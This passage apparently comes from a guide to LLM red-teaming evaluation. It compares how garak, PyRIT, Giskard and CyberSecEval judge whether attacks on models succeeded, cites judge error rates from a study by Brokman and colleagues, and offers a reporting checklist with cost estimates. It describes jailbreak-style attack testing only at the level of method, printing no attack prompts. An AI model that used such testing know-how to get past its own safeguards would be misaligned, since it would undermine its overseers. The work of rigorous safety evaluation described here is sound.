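| Giskard | With set rules or a language model, often guided by a list of requirements for the target | A web page of failed cases with inputs, replies and explanations |
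| CyberSecEval | With rules written by security experts | Success rates, and a log of every attack and reply |

The reports from garak and CyberSecEval include the replies that the judge passed, so an evaluator can sample them for missed failures. Giskard's report covers only the failed cases, so its users need to save the other replies themselves. PyRIT's judge also decides when to end a multi-turn conversation, so a false flag may end the attack too soon, but PyRIT includes a method for evaluating the judge. Brokman and colleagues' table of features doesn't cover the target's configuration, so users need to check whether their tool saves it.

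Brokman and colleagues ran the four tools on Llama 3, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small with about 5,000 prompts. They then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to measure how often each tool's judge was wrong. PyRIT's judge made the fewest errors, and the two tools that used language models as judges were more reliable than the two that used patterns and rules. In the worst case, garak had an error rate of 37 percent in detecting successful attacks. The correction formula needs separate rates for false flags and misses, so it can't use a single error rate like this one.

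Of the tools compared, garak had the widest variety of attacks and the highest reported success rates, but those rates came from its own unreliable judge. An evaluator could reasonably keep garak's attacks and have a better judge score the stored replies. This should be fairly easy because the tool, introduced in *garak* (2024), separates the probes, which supply the attacks, from the detectors, which judge the replies.

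These results are for versions from the second half of 2024, and all the tools were still changing. An evaluator who uses a newer version should retest its judge, ideally on replies from the target model.

### A reporting checklist

The costs below are estimates for the bookshop's test of 10,000 replies, based on two people labeling each reply and each taking two minutes.

| What to report | Error it helps to catch | Approximate cost |
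|---|---|---|
| The target's exact version and configuration, the dates of the test, and the number of replies with incomplete records | Findings about the wrong system | Almost nothing if the framework saves the details during the test |
| The goals, the attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and whether the success rate counts attempts or goals | Unfair comparisons | A few minutes |
| The number of failures in ten reruns of each of 20 randomly chosen flagged inputs | Failures that happened by luck | 200 queries and 200 verdicts |
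| The written success criterion, and human labels for 100 flagged and 100 passed replies | False flags and missed failures | About 13 hours of labelling |
| The judge's model, instructions and settings, with its false positive and miss rates on this target | Corrections based on a different target | No more labels, though the miss rate will be rough if failures are rare |
| A second judge's failure rate on the same replies | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | 10,000 verdicts, or an afternoon to write a script |
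| The number of flags on a target that always refuses | False flags on refusals, and a broken pipeline | One more run of the attack, with no queries to the real model |
| The results for harmless requests and for a planted fault | False flags caused by the attack, and missed failures | One more run of the attack for each control |
| The failure rate after each change to the scenario, if the report explains the failure | A wrong explanation | 20 runs per change, plus several hours of reading |
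| The observed failure rate beside the corrected one, each with its uncertainty | False precision | Less than an hour |

A team that can't afford all of these tests should start with the target that always refuses, which costs little and can reveal a useless judge within a day. If the framework passes, the team should next label 100 random flags, which one person could do in an afternoon.
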